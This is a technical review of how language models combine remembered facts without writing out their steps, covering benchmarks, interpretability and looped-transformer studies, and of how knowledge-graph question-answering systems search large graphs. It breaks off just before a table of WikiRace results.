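A correct answer does not prove that a model combined two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is her birth year, 1984, and the answer is the United States. But many texts mention both Johansson and the United States, so a model might produce the right country without working out the year. They also found that for 85% of the questions in an older set, Compositional Celebrities, the starting person and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a public training corpus.

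The SOCRATES test has 7,232 two-hop questions built from Wikidata. It includes only questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. Scoring excludes questions that a model got right with the starting entity removed, since it was probably guessing, and answers in which the model wrote out the entity that links the two facts. The score, called latent composability, is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model knows both single facts, so a low score can't be due to the model not knowing one of them.

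Without writing out the steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored highest of 41 models, at 8.4% and 7.6%. Their scores depended almost entirely on the kind of bridge, the entity that links the facts. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, they scored 82.6% and 84.5%. When it was a year, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. The overall scores are so low because 6,975 of the questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because training texts more often present facts about countries together, or already combined.

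They also built a comparison set with nearly the same mix of questions but none of the safeguards. On average, models scored about three times as high on it. Any test that does not control for shortcuts is likely to overstate how well models combine remembered facts.

Storage order alone also doesn't easily explain the gap between countries and years. If facts were stored at random, they would be in the right order as often for years as for countries, so both rates should be about 50%.

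### Newer models and longer chains

By January 2026 the best models were much better at this. One set of questions from that month chains facts through numbers. A typical two-hop question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The three-hop version is on what day of the month that winner was born. Guessing the most common answer scores less than 5%. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. No model was clearly above chance at four hops.

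The bridges here are numbers, much like the years GPT-4o failed on. The two tests are not directly comparable, though, because SOCRATES counts only questions whose single facts the model knows and removes any that are guessable. Accuracy also depends on which facts the questions use. On a selection of better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. There is also a small risk that Gemini 3 Pro's scores are too high. The model has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the test started its answers for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have taken place without showing up.

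Those results came from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. This filler contains no information about the answer, but it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% at two hops and from 18% to 34% at three. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. Extra words let the model do more computation in parallel, but at every word a layer can only read what lower layers have computed. Neither method should therefore help if the order of the layers is the only obstacle. The gains suggest that models often fail for some other reason, for example because their first attempt to find the bridge is too weak.

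GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in the autumn of 2026, is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at multi-hop questions without written steps. Astra also improved sharply on broader tests that measure a time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" means chain of thought) covers 14 models and 43 benchmarks. It estimates GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning at about three minutes, and finds that the figure has doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from three minutes to fifteen would have taken more than two years. The estimate for Astra is imprecise because the model gets nearly every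 task in the test suite right, including those that need several look-ups in a row.

### The same chains from memory and from the prompt

Unlike the tests above, *ImplicitHop* separates how well a model combines facts from where it gets them. The benchmark has two parts, one built from Wikidata and one from random graphs. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on it in October 2026, all with reasoning turned off.

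For the Wikidata part they took 30 single-valued relations, such as director, father and birth year, between well-known entities. They then walked from entity to entity at random to make chains of one to six hops, 200 of each length. "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" is a two-hop example. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in it, or if the name of an earlier entity contained a later one. Each chain then appeared in three conditions:

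- **From the prompt.** The prompt stated the facts, but every entity had an invented name, so the model could not use its memory. Sixteen decoy chains with the same relations stood among the facts, which forced the model to follow the chain from its start.
- **From memory.** The prompt contained only the question. Detkov and colleagues scored a model only on chains whose single facts it had all answered correctly.
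- **From both.** The prompt stated the facts under their real names, among sixteen real decoy chains.

With the facts in the prompt, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three of the largest model families, answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. Accuracy then fell at different rates. Kimi scored 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six, while DeepSeek was down to chance by five hops and Nemotron by six. Chance is about 6%, since a model could guess by picking the end of one of the seventeen chains.

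From memory, the same models scored 37–64% at two hops, at most 12% from four hops on, and 2–6% at six, although they knew every fact involved. This roughly matches the crude storage model, which assumes that each fact sits in a random layer and predicts 50% for two hops and 4% for four. The match is suggestive at best, because scores would also fall this way if each additional hop had a high chance of going wrong. The memory scores may also be somewhat too high, because Detkov and colleagues removed chains whose first and last entities are directly linked in Wikidata but did not check, as Yang and colleagues did, whether those entities appear together in training texts.

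When the prompt used the real names, accuracy at six hops was 36–71%, compared with 4–29% when models had only the prompt to work from and 2–6% when they had only memory. This suggests that memory helps when the names are real.

### Why random graphs are so much harder

The other half of *ImplicitHop* gives models a network of 50 to 60 nodes with meaningless two-letter labels. The prompt lists the nodes, then the edges in the form "AB-CD", and ends with the question. Every possible edge occurs with probability

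p = 3 / (n − 1)

where n is the number of nodes, so that each node has three neighbours on average. The edges have no direction. A node counts as exactly k hops from the start only if the shortest path between them has k edges, so a direct neighbour never counts as two hops away, even if a longer path also leads to it.

Each distance has four kinds of question. The table gives the range of accuracy, in percent, for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. The other twelve models, which have between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern.

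| Question | One hop | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Is this node exactly k hops away? | 93–100 | 49–56 |
| How many nodes are exactly k hops away? | 43–69 | at most 16 |
| Name one node exactly k hops away. | 99–100 | 12–24 |
| List every node exactly k hops away. | 71–100 | at most 12 |

Most of the drop in accuracy comes at the second hop. The models could almost always name a neighbour of the start node, but they named a node two hops away only 9–40% of the time.

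In graphs like these, roughly 14% of the nodes are two hops from the start and about 25% are three hops away, so a model that named a random label would be right about that often. The models' 12–24% at three hops is therefore no better than guessing, and at two hops the weakest model did worse than guessing.

The same kind of model answered every two-hop question about Wikidata facts in the prompt, so the two tests must differ in more than length. The Wikidata questions name the relations to follow. To find the birth year of a film's director, the model has to find the line that states the director and then the line that states that person's birth year. Each relation has a single value, so the model never has to choose between lines. A random graph has no relation names. Each node has several neighbours, its label can appear on either side of the hyphen, and the question gives only the start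 and the distance.

The models also have to exclude nodes that are too close. This clearly matters for counting and listing, where one wrong inclusion makes the whole answer wrong, but it can't explain most of the failures at naming one node. A model that followed two randomly chosen edges from the start would return to the start about a third of the time, and only about one in eighteen of the other nodes it could reach is also a direct neighbour of the start. It would still be right about 65% of the time, well above the 9–40% that the models achieved. So the models seem to have trouble taking the second step at all when several edges are available. *ImplicitHop* doesn't vary the missing labels, the branching and the lack of direction separately, so it can't show which matters most.

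Other models can also easily look up labelled facts in the prompt. When the January 2026 questions came with a table for every hop, such as one listing each year's Nobel laureate, and the prompt repeated both the question and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

### Looking for the two stages inside a model

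Several groups have directly tested the two-stage account's claims about what happens inside the network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact on its own, along with 273,600 two-hop questions. They left 5% of the facts out of all these questions, so the model learned those facts only on their own.

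After long training, the model answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in two-hop questions during training. Accuracy also improved markedly when only the second fact had. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even if the first fact had appeared in two-hop questions.

To see why, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the state of a middle layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. The bridge entity was clearly readable by the fifth layer, and the probability of the final answer rose after that. They then replaced the model's internal state for the bridge with its state for the same entity taken from a different fact. In a model that had learned to generalise, the answer usually stayed correct, so the later layers were working from the bridge's state.

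Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model trains on "the birthplace of b is c", the lower layers can already find c from the name b, so the upper layers learn only to turn c into a word, not to find it. In a two-hop question, however, b only becomes available in the middle of the stack, and the remaining layers have not learned to look up its birthplace. To test this explanation, the researchers continued training only the upper layers on the held-back facts, using internal states instead of words as input and no two-hop questions. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially.

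There is some evidence of this in pretrained models. Yang and colleagues examined Mistral 7B and found traces of the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year, matching the difference in accuracy. They also followed OLMo 7B, whose complete training text is available, through 557 snapshots of its pretraining. The model answered 13 of 110 suitable questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of those it learned the two single facts before the combination. The numbers are small, but for this model Yang and colleagues could be certain that the start and the answer had never appeared together in the training text.

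Balesni and colleagues report the result that fits least well with the others. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing. To teach the skill, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer for 450 such chains, but it included only the single facts for another 243. The models learned the single facts perfectly and combined the facts in those 243 chains well when they wrote out the steps, but all four scored at chance when they didn't.

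Balesni and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3 8B store the facts in the right order, by training the first fact of each chain only into the first twelve or so layers and the second only into the next twelve. If the simplest version of the two-stage account were right, the model should then have been able to chain the facts, but its predictions stayed close to chance. They also tried adding a training signal that pushed a middle layer towards representing the bridge, and that failed too.

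The right order is therefore not enough. Zhang and colleagues' explanation may apply here too, because the layers that stored "Hay was born in Showing" learned it from sentences that contain the word "Hay", not from the internal state that "Russ's spouse" produces. Balesni and colleagues also found that the failure is narrow. The same kind of model could combine a new fact with one from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, it could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. It could also combine two new facts that appeared in the same training document or the same prompt.

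### What the training data has to contain

If models learn to look up a fact from an internal state only when training requires it, then which facts appear in composed contexts should matter more than how many facts there are in total. Karmim, Martí and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six attributes, such as birthday and university, plus one friend and one enemy. For some people, the pretraining text also included two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The others appeared only in single facts, and no one had a friend or enemy in the other group.

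With single facts alone, the models answered 97% of one-hop questions about the second group and about 1% of two-hop questions. A model with 774 million parameters did no better on the two-hop questions than one with 124 million. Karmim and colleagues then compared nine ways of adding two-hop text for the first group. After fine-tuning on questions about three quarters of that group, the best of these reached 76% on two-hop questions about the remaining quarter. Two-hop accuracy on the second group never rose above 2%, and three-hop accuracy was at chance level for both groups.

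The wording of the added text also mattered. Sentences that leave out the friend's name raised accuracy to 54%, since they force the model to find the friend internally. The same statements written as triples raised it to 71%. Sentences that name the friend didn't raise accuracy by themselves. They let the model learn the answer from the friend's name, which a two-hop question doesn't supply.

These models learned to combine facts about particular people but did not learn a general way of combining facts. The experiment is small and synthetic, and it can't show whether ordinary text, which often mentions related facts close together, gives large models enough exposure to combine facts about most entities. The results of Yang and colleagues for countries suggest that it may for some entities.

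According to Karmim and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yao and others showed that language models can learn latent k-hop reasoning, but that the training data they need grows exponentially with k. The number of possible questions also grows exponentially. A graph with 2,000 entities and 20 outgoing facts per entity has 40,000 one-hop questions, 800,000 two-hop questions and 16 million three-hop questions.

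Even combining facts in the prompt takes a lot of training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. He gave them three statements of the form "Ann was born in 1987" and three of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had them complete "Bob was born in the year of". Choosing randomly among the three years would score 33.3%.

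Nearly every model scored within five points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same models scored at least 99.1% when the prompt stated the person's year directly. These were base models, without the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The models in *ImplicitHop* had that training, and the three that answered every two-hop question from the prompt are also far larger. It is unclear which difference matters more. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning over the prompt in the pretraining text from an early stage, because later training tends to sharpen existing skills and rarely adds missing ones.

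### Running the same layers more than once

If the trouble is that a fact sits in layers that the model has already passed, one remedy is to let it pass them again. A looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a word:

h(r + 1) = f(h(r))

Here h(r) is the state after r passes, and f is the whole stack of layers, which uses the same parameters on every pass. A fact stored in any layer is therefore available again on the next pass, when the model may already have found the bridge entity.

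Kohli and colleagues tested this with the same kind of invented world and held-back facts that Zhang and colleagues used. A four-layer transformer never learned to combine the held-back facts when its layers ran once, but it did when they ran twice, after about 7,000 passes over the training data. Running the layers four times reduced this to about 2,000 passes. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the four-layer model run twice, failed however long it trained. The looped models all first memorised the training questions, then generalised to new combinations of familiar facts, and only much later learned to combine facts that had never appeared in a two-hop question.

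Running more passes when answering also let the models handle longer chains than they had trained on. But too many passes make predictions worse, a problem Kohli and colleagues call overthinking, and this keeps the method from extending to very deep chains.

Zhang and colleagues' model improved in the same way when its top four layers shared parameters with its bottom four. It then scored 97% when the second fact had never appeared in a two-hop question, and 84% when neither fact had. On sentences made from Wikidata facts, the two scores were 79% and 66%.

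A loop alone isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained on fewer two-hop sentences than Kohli and colleagues, with two rather than almost seven for each fact in the part of the world that had any. No model with a plain loop answered more than 1.2% of the questions whose bridge had never served as one in training. Zhang and Chen then built looped models that convert the bridge back into the form of an input word between the two passes, so the second pass receives it like a name in the prompt. The most reliable version for their comparison reached 99%.

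That figure comes from training the model only on the final answer of each sentence, whereas real language models learn to predict every word. When trained to predict every word, the same design peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%. At the end it still found the correct bridge in most cases and could recall every individual fact, but it could no longer take the second step. Zhang and Chen traced the decline to the words other than the answer in the two-hop sentences, but they don't know why it happens. Removing the random variation in those words reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. So the design that works in small experiments may be unstable in realistic training.

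Some people have speculated that GPT-6 Astra's latent reasoning comes from a looped design. Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, treats the reports as rumours. Without details from OpenAI, Astra's results can't count as evidence for looping.

### What writing out the steps restores

Writing out a step has a similar effect to a loop, without changing the network. Once the model has written "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the name becomes part of its input and passes through every layer from the first. It can then look up her birthplace wherever that fact is stored, in the form the model learned it.

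On SOCRATES, GPT-4o answered 92.8% of the questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning and 7.6% when it could not. There were almost no questions that it got right without writing but wrong with it. Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy with written steps varied little with the type of bridge, so most of the gap between countries and years disappeared. Accuracy increased much more with model size when models wrote out the steps than when they did not.

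Models can also combine latent and written reasoning. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that can take two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as deeply as a model that takes one, in the same number of steps.

Written steps do not help with a fact that the model can't recall. To answer where Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was born, a model must first name her son, which is the reversed fact that GPT-4 often failed to retrieve. The 92.8% accuracy excludes such cases because it counts only questions for which the model knew both facts. If GPT-4o had an independent 80% chance of knowing each fact, it would know both for 64% of questions, and its accuracy on all questions would be about 59%.

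The same multiplication makes long chains less reliable. A model that gets each written step right 90% of the time will complete a six-hop chain without error only 53% of the time. It may also write a wrong name early on and carry it through steps that are otherwise correct.

Writing out the steps is also not enough to produce a complete set of answers. To name all of Justin Bieber's siblings, for example, the model has to write out every branch, and if the facts are in a graph outside the prompt, it also has to search for them.

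## How does a model search a graph too large for its prompt?

The facts in a large graph, unlike those in the last section's tests, do not fit into a prompt. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, used a version of Freebase with about 88 million entities, 20,000 relations and 126 million triples. At 15 tokens per triple, writing out all the triples would take about 1.9 billion tokens. A prompt of a million tokens would hold about 0.05% of them, so some procedure has to pick out the useful ones.

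The best-known search procedures date from 2023 to 2025. They differ in what chooses where to search (a language model, a smaller network or a fixed rule) and in how early they discard parts of the graph. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a question asking which American directors have worked with a winner of the Best Actor Oscar. With simplified relation names, the path runs from the award along "winner" to an actor, along "worked with" to a director, and along "nationality" to the United States.

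### How quickly the paths multiply

The first hop of the Oscar question leads to 97 winners. If every entity further out has 30 links, an invented but modest number, following all of them gives 97 × 30 = 2,910 paths after two hops and 87,300 after three. At 45 tokens per path, the three-hop paths would take almost 4 million tokens. In general, a search that follows b links from every entity has bᵏ paths after k hops.

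The average number of links per entity understates how quickly paths multiply. *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Shrestha and Kim, 2025) uses a small movie graph with 43,234 entities and 134,741 triples. Its entities average 6.2 links each, counting both directions, which suggests only about 240 paths after three hops. But an entity with many links can be reached through many links, so paths lead to the most-linked entities more often than the average implies.

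The number of paths is much smaller if the search follows only the right relation at each hop. If each of the 97 winners has worked with 20 directors, there are 1,940 paths to directors. Checking the directors' nationalities adds hardly any more, since most people have only one. Most designs therefore focus on choosing relations.

### Planning the relations first

In the system of Luo and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters reads the question and writes three plans, each a sequence of relations. For the Oscar question, a good plan is "winner, worked with". A program then starts at the award and collects every chain of entities that fits a plan. Finally, the model reads these chains with the question and writes the answer. As a formula:

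P(a | q, G) = Σ P(z | q) · P(a | q, z, G)

Here q is the question, G the graph, a the answer and z a plan, and the sum runs over all plans. The first factor is the probability of writing the plan, and the second is the probability of getting from the plan to the answer.

Because a plan names no entities, all 97 winners stay in the search, and the plan still works after someone adds a 98th. A model has to learn Freebase's names for relations, so Luo and colleagues trained theirs on the shortest paths between the entities in each training question and its answers. These paths are imperfect examples because a short path can reach the right answer for the wrong reason, like the one from Justin Bieber through Stratford to Canada.

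The model writes the plan before it sees any triples, so the design fails if the model picks a wrong relation at the start. If it writes "nominee" instead of "winner", the program will collect the directors who worked with losing nominees, and every chain it returns will exist in the graph.

Luo and colleagues measured how much the plans matter by replacing them with random ones. On WebQuestionsSP, F1 fell from 70.8 to 35.2, below the 49.7 that the model scored with no retrieved paths, so the irrelevant context clearly did harm. On Complex WebQuestions, F1 fell from 56.2 to 37.6, still slightly above the 33.8 without paths.

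Even a good plan retrieves entities that don't answer the question. When Luo and colleagues skipped the last step, in which the model reads the retrieved chains, and returned every entity at the end of a chain, recall on Complex WebQuestions was 67.9% but precision was only 18.9%. One of their examples asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The plan correctly leads to the St. Louis Cardinals, but the next relation links the team to both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium. The model can identify the home stadium only in the final reading step.

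Shrestha and Kim leave out this final reading. In their system, GPT-5 mini writes one plan in one call, and a program follows it through the movie graph and returns whatever it reaches as the answer. They report an F1 above 90 on questions of up to three hops. But the graph has only nine relations, so the model has 18 choices per hop counting both directions, compared with about 40,000 in Freebase.

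A plan can still easily miss a step. To find the genres of films by the writer of "Inception", it has to go from the film to its writer, then to the writer's films, and then to their genres. One of Shrestha and Kim's example plans omits the middle step, so it would look for the genre of a person and find nothing. An empty result at least reveals the mistake, but if a plan uses a wrong relation that exists in the graph, the search can return wrong results and the mistake can go unnoticed.

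### Scoring a whole neighbourhood

Mavromatis and Karypis (2024), in *GNN-RAG*, give the search to a graph neural network, a small model that computes directly on the entities and links of a graph. A program first cuts out a dense neighbourhood around the entities in the question. Each entity v in it holds a list of numbers h, which every layer of the network updates:

h(v, l) = ψ( h(v, l − 1), Σ ω(q, r) · m(v, v′, l) )

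The sum runs over the neighbours v′ of v. The term m is the message that a neighbour sends in layer l, ω measures how well the connecting relation r fits the question q, and ψ combines the sum with the entity's previous state.

On the Oscar question, the first layer passes a signal from the award to the winners, and the second passes it on to the directors. If the United States is also a starting point, its signal reaches American directors directly, so the right answers receive both signals. After the last layer, the network scores every entity as a possible answer. A program then finds the shortest paths from the question's entities to the highest-scoring entities, writes them out as text, and gives them to a language model.

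The network scores all the candidates together and does not commit to a relation early. On the two-hop questions of WebQuestionsSP, its paths contained at least one right answer for 88.5% of questions, compared with 82.1% for the plans of Luo and colleagues. On one-hop questions, its rate was lower than theirs, at 82.4% compared with 87.1%. Mavromatis and Karypis explain that a one-hop question mainly requires matching its wording to the right relation name, which a language model does better, so they also tried giving the answering model the paths from both retrievers.

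A correct candidate can also come with a misleading path. The shortest path from the Oscar to a director may pass through the ceremony where the director won a prize, which gives the model no information about the actors the director has worked with. The coverage figures do not show such cases, and they count one right answer as success, so they are of little use for judging a question with hundreds of answers.

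G-Retriever (2024) selects a connected piece of the graph, known as a subgraph, by similarity of meaning. It converts the question, the entities and the relations into lists of numbers and finds the entities and triples closest to the question. Each of these gets a prize, which is larger the closer the match. The program then looks for the connected subgraph with the highest value, where

value = sum of the prizes − c × number of links

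and c is the cost of a link. Suppose two entities have prizes of 4 and 3 and c is 0.5. If three links connect them, the subgraph with both is worth 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, more than the 4 for the first entity alone, so the links between them come along even if they don't resemble the question. If seven links connect them, the value is 3.5, and the program drops the second entity.

The cost keeps the context short, but the prizes depend on how closely names resemble the question. The Oscar question resembles "Best Actor", "Best Actress" and "Best Director" but not "Steven Spielberg", so directors enter the subgraph mainly when they connect two better matches.

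Similarity can also confuse relations that look alike or run in opposite directions. *Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the path "founded by, CEO of", which leads from a company to its founder and on to the company the founder runs. Reversing the order of the relations gives a different path, but a method that represents each relation as a list of numbers and multiplies the lists entry by entry gives both paths the same representation, just as DistMult gives a triple and its reversal the same score.

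One way to account for the order of relations in a path is to represent each relation as a matrix, because multiplying two matrices in the opposite order usually gives a different result. A program uses these matrices to rank all the candidate paths, and a language model then chooses among the best in a single call. This reduces the number of calls, since a question often has 10 to 100 candidate paths and some systems score each one in a separate call.

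Liu, Chung and colleagues suggest two kinds of matrix, but their method distinguishes directions with only one of them. The other kind is diagonal, and diagonal matrices give the same product in either order. The matrices are also random, so two relations with nearly the same meaning get matrices as different as those of any other two. The method therefore depends on first translating the question into the graph's exact relation names.

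### Exploring one hop at a time

The designs so far choose their paths without letting the language model look at the graph on the way. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, have the model look around after every hop. They use beam search, which extends several partial paths side by side and keeps only the most promising, with three paths and at most three hops. In each round:

1. A program lists the relations attached to the current entities, and the model keeps the best three.
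2. The program fetches the entities at the other end, and the model again keeps the best three.
3. The model judges whether the paths are enough to answer the question. If they are, it answers, and otherwise the next round begins.

If the search still has not found enough information after the last round, the model answers from memory. With N paths and D rounds, the whole process takes at most 2ND + D + 1 calls to the model, or 22 in the standard setting.

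For the Oscar question, the first round finds the relation "winner" and the 97 actors, then discards 94 of them. The search can no longer reach directors who worked only with those 94. If the three remaining actors were chosen at random, a director who had worked with one winner would stay reachable 3% of the time, and a director who had worked with ten would stay reachable 28% of the time. The model cannot choose much better than at random, because nothing about the actors shows which ones worked with American directors. Liu, Zhou and Wang add that many Freebase entities have no readable name, so the model may see only a code such as "m.0f4vbz" instead of a name such as "Adrien Brody".

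Sun, Xu and colleagues tested several ways of pruning on 1,000 questions sampled from each set. Accuracy here is the share of questions for which the system's answer matched one in the answer key.

| Method of pruning | WebQuestionsSP | Complex WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT keeps three paths | 76.2 | 58.8 |
| ChatGPT keeps one path | 46.1 | 30.1 |
| Word overlap with the question replaces ChatGPT | 58.7 | 51.4 |
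| ChatGPT prunes relations, random choice of entities | 75.1 | 59.2 |

Keeping a single path lowered the score by about 30 points, so one wrong choice often leads to a wrong answer when the model has no other path to fall back on. Choosing entities at random made almost no difference on the two question sets in the table, although the model's own choice of entities accounts for up to 9 of the 22 calls. The difference is small partly because the model still sees all the entities found in a round before the program samples three for the next. On a third set, GrailQA, random choice was clearly worse, scoring 56.4% against 68.7% when the model chose.

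Plan-on-Graph (2024) adds self-correction to this kind of search. The model first splits the question into smaller goals, such as finding the winners, finding their directors and checking who is American. It keeps a record of what it has explored, and when a path seems unlikely to lead to an answer, it can return to an entity it had set aside. This repairs some early mistakes, but the model has to detect the mistake and guess which entity to return to.

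Liu, Zhou and Wang show how this fails on the question of which of Nate Robinson's teams has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". The right answer is the Washington Huskies football team. Plan-on-Graph kept returning to wrong paths, stopped after 30 calls and answered "University of Washington" from memory. Think-on-Graph gave the same wrong answer after 32 calls.

### Writing only paths that exist

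A model that writes its own paths can invent a relation or link two entities that have no connection. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) prevents this. A program lists the paths that start at the question's entities and arranges them as a tree of tokens. While a small fine-tuned model writes a path, the program blocks every next token that would leave the tree. After "Best Actor Oscar, winner", for example, the model can only continue with one of the 97 winners. A larger model, GPT-4o, then reads several of these paths and answers the question.

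This guarantees that each path exists, but not that it is relevant. The model may still choose "nominee" over "winner", because the tree contains both. Since each path ends in one entity, a model that writes ten paths can name at most ten directors, however many there are. The program also has to list the paths in advance, so the tree grows with each hop as fast as the counts above.

### Leaving the entities open

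Pruning entities is most harmful when an intermediate step has many of them, which suggests not choosing among them at all. Compositional Chain-of-Relations, a 2026 system by Liu, Zhou and Wang, searches only over relations, extending a chain one relation at a time and treating the entities in between as unknowns. For the Oscar question, the chain "winner, worked with" covers all 97 winners and all their directors. When the chain is complete, a single database query returns every director.

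Like Plan-on-Graph, the system can go back, but it returns to relations it set aside. At each hop, the model scores the possible relations and keeps three, and the program puts them on a stack with the best on top. If the chain turns out to make no sense, the program takes the next relation from the stack.

The system handles the condition "American" in a separate chain. It identifies which entities the condition applies to, finds the relation "nationality", and has the database keep only the directors whose nationality is the United States. Liu, Zhou and Wang point out that earlier systems leave such conditions to the language model's memory, so the model may wrongly recall that Tom Hooper, who is British, is American. For the question about Nate Robinson, the main chain found eight teams and the second chain, "fight song", narrowed these to the correct one, in six calls.

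They compared the cost of the three systems, all running on GPT-4.1 mini:

| System | Calls per question, WebQuestionsSP | Calls per question, Complex WebQuestions | Total tokens, Complex WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 7.8 | 19.4 | 62 million |
| Plan-on-Graph | 7.4 | 19.8 | 113 million |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 4.5 | 10.2 | 59 million |

The number of model calls can be a misleading measure of computation. The new system made about half as many calls as Think-on-Graph on Complex WebQuestions but used only 5% fewer tokens, and it used slightly more tokens on WebQuestionsSP. Plan-on-Graph's corrections used many tokens, about 32,000 per question.

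On 500 questions from Complex WebQuestions that contain an explicit condition, the new system was 68.4% accurate, compared with 54.2% for Plan-on-Graph and 50.8% for Think-on-Graph. On Complex WebQuestions as a whole, removing the second chain and letting the model judge the conditions itself lowered the system's accuracy from 67.0% to 60.3%. Removing the ability to go back lowered it further, to 57.2%.

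Choosing relations is again the remaining weak point. Every question could be answered with a chain of at most four relations, so raising the limit from four to five mostly led the search down wrong paths, and accuracy fell from 67.0% to 64.7%. Conditions about time or comparisons often match no relation in the graph, so the system relies on the model's judgement for them, as the older systems do.

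### Training an agent to search

All the step-by-step systems above rely on prompting, so they need a strong model and make many calls. In 2026 several groups trained small models to search by themselves. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (Sun, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to use a single tool. The model gives the tool a list of entities and a direction, and the tool returns a table of the adjacent triples. The model then decides whether to search again or answer.

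In the first of two training stages, a teacher model with 235 billion parameters produced example searches. Finding the right path would have been hard even for the teacher, so Sun, Hao and colleagues showed it the correct SPARQL query for each training question, which spells out the path hop by hop. The teacher followed this path with the same search tool, and the small model learned to imitate these searches given only the question.

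The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many searches and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. The reward is a product:

reward = format × correct × efficiency

The first two factors are 0 or 1. The format is valid only if the model searched at least once, which stops it from answering from memory, and the answer is correct only if it matches the complete set in the answer key. The efficiency factor starts at 1 and falls with each search beyond a set number, down to a fixed minimum. If the limit were four searches and each further one lowered the factor by 0.1, a correct answer after seven searches would score 0.7. A wrong answer scores 0 no matter how few searches the model used, so the model has no reason to give up accuracy to search less.

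This made the model reach answers in fewer searches than it did after imitation alone. Sun, Hao and colleagues report that the model beat every prompted system in their comparison on three benchmarks, including systems built on GPT-4. They trained a separate copy for each benchmark, and every copy used Freebase, so the results do not show that the skill carries over to another graph.

Their most useful finding about errors is that the model lost answers when an earlier version of the tool accepted only one entity per call. When a hop led to many entities, such as the nodes Freebase uses for an actor's individual film roles, the model often searched from only a few of them, though it had no instruction to discard any. Letting the tool accept a list made this much less likely, because the model now makes one decision instead of dozens. The 97 Oscar winners would fit in such a list, but the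 model has to write out every code in it, which would hardly work for the 1,940 paths one hop later.

Other systems trained in similar ways make different compromises. According to Sun, Hao and colleagues, EoG (2026) extracts a subgraph in advance and puts it into the prompt, so the model cannot find an answer that the extraction missed. KG-Hopper (2026) searches the live graph, but during training its reasoning is graded by a language model with 70 billion parameters, which can make mistakes.

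### Finding a way through Wikipedia

Most questions in these benchmarks require only short paths. Liu, Zhou and Wang found that 2,960 of the 3,520 test questions in Complex WebQuestions have a main path of one or two hops. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tests much longer searches with a game that people play on Wikipedia. The player has to get from one page to another, such as from "Banana" to "Ferrari", by clicking links.

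The graph, from a snapshot of June 2025, contains 549,232 pages, all reachable from one another. At each step the prompt contains the title of the current page, the target, the pages already visited and up to 50 links, and the model chooses one link to follow. The prompt does not include the text of the page, and the model has 30 steps to reach the target. The difficulty depends on the length of the shortest route, which is three or four steps in the 200 easy games, five or six in the 150 medium ones, and seven or eight in the 100 hard ones.

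Wikipedia's links have no relation names, so the model has to guess from a title what lies behind it. It also follows a single path, like the version of Think-on-Graph that kept one path. These are the percentages of games that some of the models completed in February 2026:

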